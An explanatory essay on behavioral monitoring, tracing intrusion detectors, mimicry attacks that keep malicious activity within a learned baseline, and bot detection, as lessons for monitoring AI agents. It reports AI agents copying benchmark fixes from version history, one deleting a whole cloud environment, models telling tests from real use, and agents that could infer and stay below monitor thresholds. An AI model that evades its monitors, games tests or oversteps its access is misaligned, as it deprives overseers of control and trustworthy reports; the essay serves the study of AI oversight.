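# What bot detection teaches about monitoring AI agents by their behavior

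## What behavioral monitoring is and why AI agents raise the question again

Behavioral monitoring means judging an actor by what it does over time rather than by its identity or credentials. A thief who has the right password will pass a password check, so the defender has to look at what the thief does next on the account, such as which files they open, at what hours, and how fast. Companies use behavioral monitoring against employees and intruders who misuse access, and websites use it against bots, programs that act on a website or service, often while posing as human users.

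The idea goes back to 1987, when the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model for detecting intrusions on a single computer. Denning reasoned that exploiting a system's weaknesses means using it abnormally, so "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage." Gates and Taylor disputed Denning's premise in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (2006), arguing that it may have suited single machines in 1987 but failed on large, highly variable networks, where attacks can look ordinary and harmless events can look strange.

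Since then, bot operators have become good at making their bots look ordinary. Companies have also begun to give long tasks to AI agents, which are language models that work over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Defenders want to monitor these agents by their behavior too, but an agent may be able to work out what its monitor looks for.

### How a baseline works

A baseline is the recorded pattern of normal behavior against which a defender compares new behavior. The textbook account is the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

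An anomaly monitor is software that raises an alert when behavior departs from a baseline. The defender first chooses a feature to measure, such as the number of files an office account opens per day. (NIST's suggestions include e-mails sent, failed logins and processor load.) To establish the baseline, the software records that feature during ordinary work for a training period, typically of days and sometimes of weeks. Suppose the account averages 40 files a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread around the average) of 10. The defender then sets a threshold. Gates and Taylor mention two standard deviations as one possible choice, which here means 60 files. If the account opens 400 files one day, the count is 36 standard deviations above the average, and the software raises an alert.

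The monitor can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert about harmless activity, and a false negative is harmful activity that raises no alert. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, ordinary work will cross the 60-file line on about 2 percent of days. That figure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Suppose a thief with the password copies 15 files a day on top of the owner's work. The total averages 55 and crosses the line on about 31 percent of days, so the monitor misses the theft on the other 69 percent. Lowering the threshold to 50 cuts the misses to 31 percent of days, but ordinary work then sets off an alert on 16 percent of days. According to NIST, reducing one kind of error increases the other in most cases. The share of alerts that are real also depends on the base rate, which is the share of monitored cases that are harmful.

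A static baseline grows less accurate as people's work changes, until someone rebuilds it. A dynamic baseline avoids this problem by updating continually, but NIST warned that if an attacker increases their activity slowly enough, it can be included in the baseline as normal. The same happens if the attacker is already active during the training period.

### Unusual and harmful are different things

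An anomaly monitor measures how far activity is from a baseline. It doesn't measure harm, and both typical and unusual activity is sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | An employee opens the usual 40 files and works on them. | An employee opens the usual 40 files and copies some for a competitor. |
| **Unusual** | Monthly maintenance moves very large files, which never happened during the training period. | A newly infected computer starts sending out e-mail in large numbers. |

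An anomaly monitor separates the rows of this table, but the defender wants to separate the columns, so the monitor works to the extent that the two divisions coincide. The columns also vary from site to site, because what counts as harmful depends on local policy. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military site might treat as malicious and a university as normal. The same monitor with the same settings would then have very different false positive rates at the two sites.

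A recent case from the usual-but-harmful cell involves an AI agent. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, was given a routine maintenance task. It chose to delete and rebuild the whole environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) notes that this set off no standard security alarm. The agent had legitimate access, so there was no break-in to detect. The case fits the cell only imperfectly, because whether behavior looks usual depends on which features a monitor records. Deleting an entire environment is presumably rare, so a monitor that counted deletions might have caught it.

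### AI agents and their transcripts

An agent asked to fix a bug might read the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and edit the file again. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes agents more generally as working over many turns, calling tools, changing the state of the systems they work on and adapting to intermediate results. The full record of a run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a transcript. Some developers call it a trace, as OpenAI's *Trace grading* does.

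Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome of its run. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. For monitoring, the agent's account of its work and the state of the database are therefore separate pieces of evidence.

A language model typically produces written reasoning before and between its actions. Researchers call this its chain of thought, and this part of the transcript has no counterpart in the history of bots. A website receives only a bot's clicks and requests, while the company that runs an AI agent can often read text that looks like the agent's plans. Because the model generated that text, it is evidence about what the agent will do but does not guarantee it.

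Baselines made for people fit agents badly. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security officer at Exabeam, a company that sells behavioral analytics, points out that activity at 3 a.m. is suspicious for an office worker but normal for an agent, and that an agent may contact dozens of services within seconds as part of one legitimate job. The natural remedy is to compare an agent with its own past or with similar agents. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft with no standing as an internet standard, proposes a way to do this. It defines a baseline as a statistical model of the normal behavior of one agent, or of a peer group, over a set period. To guard against slow corruption of the baseline, it prescribes keeping a long-term reference beside the constantly updated one and treating a widening gap between them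 as a warning.

Even so, it is hard to set a narrow baseline for an agent with open-ended work. The same agent can behave differently on two attempts at the same task, and good work can be unexpected. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model "failed" a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result. An anomaly monitor could well have flagged that run, but whether the run was objectionable depends on what the user and the airline wanted.

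### Anomaly monitors and judging monitors

Questions of that sort call for a judging monitor, usually an AI model, which reads a record of actions and decides whether they break a rule or go against the user's intent. It doesn't need a baseline, but it needs some indication, from its instructions or its training, of what a violation looks like. An anomaly monitor doesn't, which is its main appeal, since nobody can list every form of misbehavior in advance.

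The anomaly monitor in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) learns only from successful runs. Before each action, it reads the model's activations, the several thousand numbers that represent the network's current state, and it learns the average and standard deviation of each. For a new run, it computes how many standard deviations each number is from its average, then takes the root mean square of these distances as the step's score. The run's score is its highest step score. This monitor measures the model's internal state rather than its outward behavior, but it uses the same calculation as the office account example, repeated over thousands of features.

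*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports a case in which the two approaches gave different results. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known software faults, some agents had found the official repair in the project's stored version history and copied it. When the researchers showed such an action to a judging monitor, the model Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the action as not suspicious and called looking through the history "a routine investigation step." It recognized the problem only when the researchers also gave it the report of the exploit.

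Their own tool, Hodoscope, splits transcripts into single actions, has a language model summarize each one in general terms, and places the summaries on a map where similar actions lie close together. It then highlights regions where one group of runs is denser than the others, which serve as a baseline. For instance, it can compare one model's runs with those of other models on the same test. In a set of about 4,000 actions by one model on SWE-bench, the history lookups made up only 2 percent but still formed a visible cluster. On another programming test, Commit0, the comparison revealed a previously unknown copying loophole. After the test's maintainers closed it, the score of MiniMax-M2.5, the model that had stood out, fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent.

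Four other models lost about 12 points each on Commit0, so the model that stood out was not the only one that copied. If all the models had copied equally often, the comparison would not have highlighted it. Zhong and colleagues stress that many distinctive patterns are legitimate differences in strategy, and they leave it to a human reviewer to judge each one. They also found that adding examples found by comparison to the instructions of weaker judging monitors made those monitors somewhat more accurate.

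An actor has to look ordinary to evade an anomaly monitor, but it has to look justified to evade a judging monitor, which can flag an ordinary action that breaks a rule.

### An actor that can reason about its monitor

Imitation means deliberately keeping one's behavior within the monitor's baseline. In the office example, a thief who knows about the 60-file line could hold each day's total to 55, and the daily count would never trigger an alert. But copying 360 files would then take about 24 working days instead of one. The monitor therefore still slows down an intruder who evades it, and how much that helps depends on whether the harm needs volume or speed.

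An adaptive adversary is an opponent who changes its behavior in response to the detector. A cybersecurity practitioner interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues recalled that defenders noticed automated attacks ran too regularly, attackers then randomized their timing, and defenders began looking for the randomizing algorithms. Another interviewee called anomaly detection the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before, but added that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity. Both accounts are expert judgments, not test results.

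Bots have mostly adapted to detection because people noticed that a site had blocked their program and rewrote it. An AI agent might do some of that work itself during a task. Sharif lists as one threat a compromised agent that infers the detection thresholds and stays below them, and recommends that operators keep thresholds secret and partly random. There is evidence for one part of this behavior. According to Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the government-backed report of that name, models are learning to tell safety tests from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists tests that models cannot distinguish from real settings as a research priority. To imitate a baseline of normal behavior, though, an agent would also need to know what that baseline looks like and have a reason to copy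 it.

AI control is the field that does not wait to find out whether a given model has such a reason. It is research on safeguards meant to hold even if the AI is working against them, or, as AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* puts it, safety measures "robust to intentional subversion by AI systems." (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

Bots came to pass as normal, which raises the question of whether monitoring for deviation can work on systems that can reason about the monitor. The record of bots answers this only as far as the two situations are alike, and they differ in several ways. A website's operator sees an anonymous visitor from outside and has to guess its purpose, while a company that runs an AI agent assigns the task, chooses the tools, holds the transcript and can stop the run. The agent also differs from a bot. A bot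 copies human mouse movements because a programmer wrote it that way, whereas an agent's training data may have included material about monitoring, and the agent may be able to work out what a monitor would find normal without being told.

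## Intrusion detectors that learned how programs normally behave, 1996 to 2010

The earliest well-documented case of imitation defeating a learned baseline comes from research on Unix, a family of operating systems common on servers. In 1996, a group based at the University of New Mexico built a detector that learned how a program normally behaves. In 2002, researchers elsewhere showed how an attacker who knew how the detector worked could do harm while keeping the program's behavior within the patterns it had learned.

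Most anomaly monitors of the time profiled users. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs instead, because people change their habits while a program mostly runs the same code from day to day. They focused on programs with full control of the machine, such as sendmail, which delivers mail, and lpr, which sends files to a printer. An intruder who subverts one of these programs can gain its powers. The "self" of the title comes from immunology. The group wanted a computer to distinguish its own normal activity from foreign activity, roughly as the immune system distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones.

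### Recording short sequences of system calls

A program has to ask the operating system to open a file or start another program, and each such request is a system call. The New Mexico detector recorded only the order of these calls, ignoring their timing and their arguments (the details of a request, such as which file to open). Two complete runs of a large program rarely produce the same sequence of calls, but the same short sequences keep recurring.

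Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, explain the method with a toy trace of seven calls, in which "mmap" is a request to map a file into memory:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

A window three calls long slides along the trace one call at a time and stops in five positions. The last position shows the same three calls as the first, so the baseline consists of four sequences:

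- open, read, mmap
- read, mmap, mmap
- mmap, mmap, open
- mmap, open, read

Suppose a later run has "open" in fourth place instead of "mmap". The window again has five positions, and three of them include the changed call. None of those three sequences is in the baseline, so the detector counts three mismatches out of five, or 60 percent. Real traces contain thousands of calls, and a short attack changes only a small part of them, so real percentages are much lower.

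The 1996 version stored pairs of calls with the distance between them (for example, "read" one place after "open"), and the 1998 version stored exact sequences of ten calls. Both baselines were meant to cover only part of what the program can do. Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguish normal behavior from legal behavior. A program that runs out of disk space may execute error-handling code, which is legal but not normal, and an administrator would want to know about it. They assumed that attacks also make a program depart from its normal behavior.

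### What the detector caught

To build a baseline for sendmail, Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 test messages that varied in length, content, forwarding and other respects. Sendmail made more than 1.5 million system calls to process them, yet the baseline for windows of six calls had only about 1,500 entries. In a shorter run, almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other common programs behaved quite differently, with mismatches of about 5 to 32 percent against sendmail's baseline.

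The group then ran real attacks on sendmail and lpr. It also tested one ordinary fault and two attacks that failed because the system had been patched. The results for windows of six were as follows.

| Event | Type | Mismatches | Share of trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appending a message to a protected file | Successful attack | 95 | 4.1% |
| Overflowing sendmail's memory through the system log (four runs) | Successful attack | 137 to 470 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
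| Overwriting a file through the print queue | Successful attack | 12 | 1.4% |
| Writing a file through an old mail alias | Successful attack | 24 | 0.3% |
| Two attacks on a patched system | Failed attacks | 36 and 157 | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two mail accounts forwarding to each other endlessly | Accidental fault | 58 | 1.8% |

Every attack showed up in the results, although the detector had no description of any of them. But the forwarding loop, which involved no attacker, had a higher percentage than the print-queue attack, the mail-alias attack and one of the four system-log runs, so no threshold could have flagged every attack without also flagging the loop. The group avoided this problem by reporting the percentages without setting a threshold.

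The experiment also gave little evidence about false positives, because the researchers added a new pattern to the baseline whenever a normal message caused a mismatch. This guaranteed a perfect score on those messages. The 1998 study therefore also collected data from computers in everyday use.

Forrest and colleagues expected their detector to miss some attacks. In one kind, an intruder gets hold of a file just before a program restricts access to it, and the program still makes its usual system calls. They also expected to miss an intruder using someone else's account, because the intruder may never change how a privileged program behaves.

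### Attacks rewritten to fit the baseline

The 1996 attacks were not designed to evade this detector. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked what would happen if attackers tried to evade it, as they expected once such detectors became common. They tested pH, a descendant of the 1996 system that also slows a program down when mismatches accumulate. It was the only working detector of this type whose source code they could obtain.

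They trained pH for two days on hundreds of downloads from a file server and confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server. Then they wrote software to search for a version of the attack built only from sequences in the baseline. The search found none, because the attack needed three calls that could not occur in any combination of those sequences.

The attack as published gave the intruder an interactive session with full control of the machine. Wagner and Soto reasoned that a hidden administrator account might serve an intruder equally well, and it could be created without the three unreachable calls. This time the search found a sequence, about 135 calls long. Eight of the calls do the harm, and the others only make every window match. The sequence caused no mismatches, so lowering the threshold would not have caught it. Finding it took a few hours once the software was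 written.

Such a route can exist because the detector records the order of calls, while the harm depends on their effects, and many different orders have the same effect. Ignoring arguments makes this easier still: opening a shared library and opening the password file both count as "open". The length of the window matters too. In the toy example, consider a longer run:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

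This run never occurred in training, but every three-call window in it matches one of the four recorded sequences. A five-call window would catch it, because "mmap, open, read, mmap, mmap" is new. But longer windows also make more harmless runs look new, so they need more training data.

Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, started from such blind spots. They identified the unusual sequences that a New Mexico detector could not register, then altered common attacks until these sequences were the only traces left. They worked independently of Wagner and Soto and used a different method, and Wagner and Soto describe the two sets of results as in agreement.

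Wagner and Soto acknowledged that they had tested only one attack on one server program, with one operating system and one detector. They checked their sequence against the recorded baseline but never built it into a working attack or ran it on a protected machine. They also assumed that the intruder could take over the server program without making any unusual calls, which they say is true of many attacks but not all.

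Wagner and Soto also assumed that the attacker roughly knows the baseline. The New Mexico group had hoped that each site would have its own baseline, because sites configure and use their software differently, so that an attack that passed at one site might be noticed at another. Wagner and Soto replied that the same software in the same configuration behaves much the same everywhere, so an attacker could study several similar machines and rely only on behavior common to them all. This is plausible for standard software, but they did not measure how well an attacker could predict a site's baseline this way, or how much protection differences between sites would give.

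### Richer baselines and what they cost

Wagner and Soto advised designers to monitor the arguments and error codes of system calls as well as the calls, and to keep the baseline as small and precise as possible. Several groups built detectors of this kind.

Some detectors learned which arguments normally accompany each system call, such as the usual length and characters of a file name. They could then distinguish a request for the password file from a request for a shared library. But arguments vary far more than the order of calls. A mail server, for example, handles new names and addresses all day. These detectors needed several statistical models for each kind of argument and a way to combine their scores, and they still accepted harmful requests whose arguments fell within the usual range.

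David Wagner and Drew Dean had taken a different approach in *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis* (2001). Their software analyzed a program's source code to work out the orders in which the program could make system calls. The method needs no training period, and in principle it produces no false positives, because a program running its own code can't depart from the model. But the model accepts all legal behavior, including the rare paths that Hofmeyr and colleagues deliberately left out, so an imitator has more sequences to choose from. A more precise version of the model kept track of which function had called which, but it slowed some programs too much to be practical.

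Other detectors also checked where in the program each call came from and which functions were active at the time. *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* (Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues) showed that attackers could evade these detectors too, and *A practical mimicry attack against powerful system-call monitors* (Parampalli, Sekar and Johnson, 2008) described a simpler way to do it.

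These detectors left attackers less freedom than the 1996 system had. Even pH had ruled out the original form of Wagner and Soto's attack. But nobody had shown that these limits were enough to prevent serious harm.

### Why anomaly detection stayed mostly in papers

The comparison with immune systems had led to a variety of prototypes by the time Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji reviewed the subject in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (2008). Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who worked on monitoring real networks, observed in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that researchers had published many anomaly detectors for network traffic, often with excellent results, but network operators relied almost entirely on detectors that look for known attacks. Machine learning had meanwhile succeeded commercially in product recommendation and spam filtering. Sommer and Paxson attributed this difference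 in commercial success to the nature of the task.

Machine learning, they argue, is better at recognizing things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from large collections of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly monitor has examples of ordinary traffic only and has to treat everything else as suspect. That would be sound if the examples covered all ordinary traffic, the "closed world" of the title. But traffic on real networks varies enormously from hour to hour, and new software and odd but harmless faults keep producing patterns that nobody has recorded.

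Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shopper ignores a poor book recommendation, but an analyst may spend an hour on a false alert, and a missed attack can do far more damage than that. Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alerts false.

Sommer and Paxson use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between reporting that some traffic is unusual and telling an operator whether it is an attack and what to do about it. For example, the 58 mismatches from the 1996 forwarding loop correctly indicated abnormal behavior, but the number alone didn't show whether to call the security team or fix two mail settings.

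The published results were weaker evidence than they looked because many researchers tested on the same simulated data, as privacy concerns kept them from getting most real traffic. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared one widely used simulated dataset, made for the US military's research agency, with real traffic from a university department's server. They found artifacts of the simulation that could let a monitor recognize attacks for reasons unrelated to the attacks. When they mixed real traffic into the data, the monitors they tested detected fewer attacks. The artifacts are an extreme case of an incidental signal, a trace that reveals an actor today but could disappear because the actor doesn't need it for what it does.

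Imitation plays only a small part in this explanation. Sommer and Paxson considered deliberate evasion a lesser concern for most sites, because most attackers at the time were looking for any vulnerable machine and had no reason to study one network's monitor. Anomaly detection had therefore disappointed operators before many attackers needed to imitate normal behavior. The argument applies less strongly to system calls than to network traffic, because a single program behaves far more regularly than a network. Sommer and Paxson recommended choosing a narrow, well-understood task, and monitoring one mail program comes close to that.

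### What has changed since

Newer detectors record much more context. Many build a provenance graph, a map of which programs each program started, which files it read and which connections it opened. They then look for unusual structures in the graph. An attack made of ordinary steps may still stand out because of how those steps connect. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Akul Goyal and colleagues tested several of these detectors on public test data and were able to hide attacks among the activity of ordinary programs every time, without changing what the attacks did. The extra context had improved detection of attackers who didn't try to hide, but these detectors had not solved the problem Wagner and Soto raised.

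Testing has also remained weak. Daniel Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022) and found at least three methodological pitfalls in each, such as unrepresentative data or unrealistic laboratory conditions.

System calls now have a more modest use in prevention. Linux lets a program or its operator specify in advance which calls the program may make, and refuses the others. Docker, a popular tool for running programs in isolation, blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls by default. Such a filter doesn't depend on judging whether a call is suspicious, so an attacker can't get a blocked call through by imitating normal behavior. But it can't prevent harm done through calls the program needs for its work.

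## Website tests based on mouse movement and typing, 2000 to 2024

The New Mexico detector compared a program with its own past. A website can rarely do that, because many of its visitors are strangers, so it has to compare each visitor with people in general. From about 2000, sites did this by giving visitors a puzzle. Researchers then learned to tell people from bots by how they moved the mouse and typed, and in 2018 Google introduced a test that visitors don't notice. Bot programmers responded to each change. The results below concern detectors and bots from before language-model agents began to operate ordinary browsers.

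### From puzzles to observation

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and impossible for programs, such as reading distorted letters. Sites put these puzzles on registration forms, online polls and comment boxes. By 2004, researchers were already solving text puzzles with machine learning (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, 2024). Designers added distortion and later switched to pictures, but many of the new puzzles were hard for people too.

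A puzzle also tests a visitor at only one moment. *Blog or block* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2013) points out that a person can help a bot pass the check at login, after which the bot can use the account without help. Requiring a new puzzle before every comment would make this harder, but few people would put up with it.

Sites could instead observe visitors without asking them anything. The simplest tests checked only whether a visitor had used a mouse or keyboard. This caught the most common comment bots of the time, which sent a completed form straight to the server without using a browser. To catch bots that opened the page and generated artificial clicks and keystrokes, a site had to look at how the visitor moved the mouse and typed.

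### What separated people from bots

Much of the early work came from Haining Wang's group at the College of William and Mary. In 2008, Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues measured 14 types of chat bot on a commercial network for *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, and found that people behaved in more complex ways than the bots. The group later developed what it called human observational proofs, which use a user's observed behavior, rather than a test, as evidence that the user is human.

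*Battle of Botcraft* (Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues, 2009) applied the idea to World of Warcraft, an online game in which bots collected virtual money that their owners could sell. The game's maker already scanned players' computers for known bot programs, but Glider, a popular bot, could evade the scan. The researchers recorded 55 hours of play by 30 people and 40 hours by Glider in ten configurations.

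| Measurement | Glider | People | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses less than 0.1 seconds apart | 16.2% | 3.2% | Fingers have to travel between presses |
| Keys held for less than 0.12 seconds | 36.9% | 3.9% | A finger takes time to lift |
| Drags finished within 0.3 seconds | 100% | 56.6% | Software moves the cursor without a hand |
| Perfectly straight mouse movements | 81.7% | 14.1% | A hand seldom moves in an exact line |

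The researchers measured straightness by dividing the distance between the start and end of a movement by the length of the path. A straight path scores 1, and a cursor that travels 625 pixels to reach a point 500 pixels away scores 0.8.

Glider also pressed keys 1 second or 5.5 seconds apart unusually often, probably because it checked its character's position on fixed timers. It tended to return the cursor to its exact starting point, which people never did. People moved the cursor faster along diagonals than horizontally or vertically, and slightly faster upward than downward, which the researchers attributed to the anatomy of the hand. Glider's cursor speed had no clear relation to direction.

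Most of these differences are incidental signals. Straight lines and regular timers are the easiest behavior to program, but a bot doesn't need them to kill monsters and collect treasure, so a programmer who learned that they gave the bot away could replace them.

The group's detector, a neural network, classified actions in blocks of four. One block was weak evidence because the network classified only about 97.6 percent of the bot's blocks and 96.1 percent of people's blocks correctly. The detector therefore decided by majority vote over nine blocks, or 36 actions, which took about 40 seconds of play. With a stricter threshold as well, it identified the bot in 99.8 percent of decisions about the bot and never flagged a human player.

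Each test used players or bot configurations that the network had not seen in training, which makes the result more credible. But the researchers chose the threshold and the number of blocks because that combination produced no false positives on these players. Even if they had chosen both in advance, a test of 30 people with no false positives could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a false positive rate of almost one in ten. In a smaller test on a different bot in a different game, the same network caught the bot 86.4 percent of the time and flagged none of the five people. The researchers adjusted the threshold for this test but did not retrain the network.

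Chu and colleagues had a much larger sample. They recorded 1,078 signed-in members of a busy blog site on a single day and compared them with 32 hours of activity by comment bots. The cursor averaged 427 pixels per second for people and 1,521 for bots. They also calculated the entropy of the gaps between a visitor's actions, a measure of irregularity that is low when the timing follows a pattern. Their detector caught 97.9 percent of the bots, with a false positive rate of 0.2 percent. They ran the bots themselves, using a few existing tools, because they couldn't tell which of the site's visitors were bots. The 97.9 percent therefore applies only to those tools.

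These results are far better than those that disappointed network operators in the same years, but the task was easier in several ways. The detectors learned from examples of both people and bots, not from normal behavior alone. The base rate of bots was also high. Chu and colleagues cite an estimate that bots wrote about 83 percent of blog comments, which would mean 830 of every 1,000 comments came from bots and 170 from people. At the reported rates, the detector would catch about 813 of the bot comments and flag fewer than one of the human comments, so nearly every alert would be correct. Mistakes also did less harm, since a site could ask a flagged visitor to solve a puzzle.

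### Bots that learned from recordings of people

Gianvecchio and colleagues expected bot programmers to respond by imitating human behavior. They wrote that copying one feature, such as the time between keystrokes, would be fairly easy. Copying them all would take more than 40 statistical models, one for each measurement of each type of action, and even those would miss the relations between actions. They hoped to make imitation difficult but didn't expect to prevent it.

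Members of the group later built such a bot. For *Evasive Bots Masquerading as Human Beings on the Web*, Jin, Offutt and Zheng recorded 35 people using Gmail, Facebook, Twitter, Google News and Blogger. They fitted statistical models to the recordings, and the bot drew its timing and cursor directions from those models. On a test site the researchers had built, it passed every check that tested only for the presence of human activity.

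They did not run it against a statistical detector such as the one from 2009. They measured how closely its behavior resembled that of the people, on the assumption that a close match would escape detection. To do this, they sorted each kind of behavior into ranges and compared the share of actions in each range. If *p* is the people's share and *q* the bot's, the distance between them is the sum over all ranges of

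½ (*p* + *q*) × |log(*p*/*q*)|

Identical behavior gives a distance of zero. Suppose 20 percent of people's clicks come less than a second after the previous one, compared with 10 percent of the bot's. With natural logarithms, these clicks add 0.10 to the distance. The remaining clicks, 80 percent for people and 90 percent for the bot, add another 0.10, for a total of 0.20.

The best timing model varied from site to site, and people's timing differed considerably, which made it easier for the bot to pass as human. The directions of cursor movements were much more consistent across people. A detector could therefore set a strict threshold, and Jin and colleagues concluded that none of their models could consistently avoid an alarm, although some came close on Facebook and Blogger. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the approach would evade any existing detector. They had also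 compared only one measurement at a time, while the 2009 detector combined several.

They advised defenders to consider what a visitor is trying to achieve. A bot that earns money from ad clicks can avoid incidental signs of automation, such as a straight cursor path, and add pauses and idle mouse movements between clicks, but it still has to click on the ads.

### Google's risk scores

Version 2 of reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used CAPTCHA service, came out in 2014 and shows a box labeled "I'm not a robot". When a visitor clicks it, software assesses the risk that the visitor is a bot and shows picture puzzles only if it rates the risk as high. According to *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021), the assessment draws on the visitor's browser and on Google's tracking cookies, small files that let Google recognize a returning browser. People with no history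 on Google's services generally get harder puzzles. Version 3, released in October 2018, has no puzzles and instead gives each request a score. The site decides what to do with visitors who have poor scores.

Google did not publish how it weighs these signals, so researchers had to infer it from outside. Plesner and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested a bot that used an image-recognition model on Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA version 2. They changed the bot's behavior step by step and counted how many picture challenges it had to complete before the page accepted it.

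| Condition | Average challenges | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No cursor movement | 19.2 | 13 |
| Cursor moves in straight lines | 9.7 | 7 |
| Cursor moves in curves | 8.4 | 5 |
| Curves, plus a real user's cookies and browsing history | 2.7 | 2 |

Moving the cursor at all halved the number of challenges. The shape of the path made no significant difference, although it had been very informative in the 2009 study. The counts varied widely from run to run, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few challenges. Adding a real person's cookies and history cut the average by another two thirds.

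Plesner and colleagues conclude that version 2 relies heavily on cookies and history. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't establish that history mattered more than movement. They always added history last and never tried it with a motionless cursor, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of history and movement. They also supplied both cookies and browsing history, although a web page should be able to read only the cookies.

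With history in place, the bot needed an average of 2.7 challenges and the one person who took the test under the same conditions needed 3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The system did react to repeated runs from the same internet address. The number of challenges jumped after 20 runs, and the researchers gave up at about 200.

The earlier *Dazed & Confused* (2023) also describes cookies as the main input to version 2's risk analysis. A survey of CAPTCHA research, *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021), reports an experiment by Suphannee Sivakorn and colleagues in which a cookie from nine days of browsing, all of it automated, was enough to pass the checkbox. The faked history took nine days to prepare, whereas an artificial mouse movement takes less than a second.

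A cookie records past behavior, but it works much like a credential because whoever holds it benefits from that record. A bot with a real user's cookies was like a thief with the right password. When Google moved from cursor movements to cookies, it partly returned to judging visitors by who they appear to be rather than by what they do.

### Adding signals, and learning to generate them

Other defenders combined evidence from several kinds of behavior. In an earlier study, Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues had tested a detector that used server logs, which record the pages a visitor requests and when. It scored above 95 percent on simple scripts but only about 55 percent on bots that ran in a real browser, where guessing would score 50. In *Detection of advanced web bots* (2021), they therefore added a second detector that examined mouse movements.

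One study tested detection from logs and mouse movements on bots that moved the mouse as if following lines of text and tended to stay on one topic, as people do. The test used 15 bot sessions and 15 human sessions, all by the researchers themselves. Detection was correct in 87 percent of sessions using the logs alone and 93 percent using mouse movements alone.

The results depended heavily on how the two detectors were combined. When a flag from either one was enough, no bot got through, but the false positives added up. The log detector had wrongly flagged one human session and the mouse detector two others, so the combination flagged all three, a fifth of the human sessions.

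The method that worked best gave priority to the mouse data. Each detector produced a score from 0 (human) to 1 (bot). If the mouse score was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3, the system used that score alone. Otherwise it averaged the mouse and log scores and flagged the visitor as a bot if the average was 0.5 or higher. For example, a visitor with a mouse score of 0.6 and a log score of 0.2 would average 0.4 and pass as human. The method classified all 30 sessions correctly.

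That test was very small, but a second one with 28 new people also gave high accuracy, even though the detectors had not been trained on data from them. The new people's behavior varied more than the researchers' had, while the bots still behaved alike, so the bots were easier to pick out. But none of these bots changed its behavior in response to detection. Iliou and colleagues also note that they had not designed the system to catch bots that replay a recording of a real person.

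By then, other researchers were training neural networks to generate mouse movements. In *DMTG*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step. They trained it on a million samples from public recordings of people, including mouse movements from 120 participants. Detectors were on average about 5 to 10 percent less accurate on the mouse paths it generated than on those from rival generators.

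That comparison is with other bots, so it doesn't mean the detectors failed. In one test they still classified about 87 to 92 percent of cases correctly, though they had been almost perfect against some older generators. In a second test, several detectors scored below 80 percent. A site that observed many movements by the same visitor could do better than this, as the nine-block vote did in 2009, unless the detector repeated the same mistake. Liu and colleagues say their bot came close to human pass rates on commercial systems, but they withheld the figures.

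Their study also shows how detection research helped people who build bots. When they list what earlier generators lacked, they cite findings from detection studies, for example that people never repeat a movement exactly and make more superfluous movements than bots do. Their model also reproduced a difference in acceleration between upward and downward movements, which is closely related to the asymmetry that Gianvecchio and colleagues had reported 15 years earlier. To explain why a detector works, researchers have to describe what distinguishes people from bots, and programmers can use that description to decide what to change in their bots.

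Keeping the features secret would have given only limited protection. A mouse-movement detector compares visitors with people in general, and anyone can record people using a mouse. Recordings that can train a detector can also train a generator of fake movements, which may reproduce features that nobody has named. Defenders therefore had a reason to add signals that such recordings don't contain, such as a visitor's IP address, browsing history and sequence of page requests.

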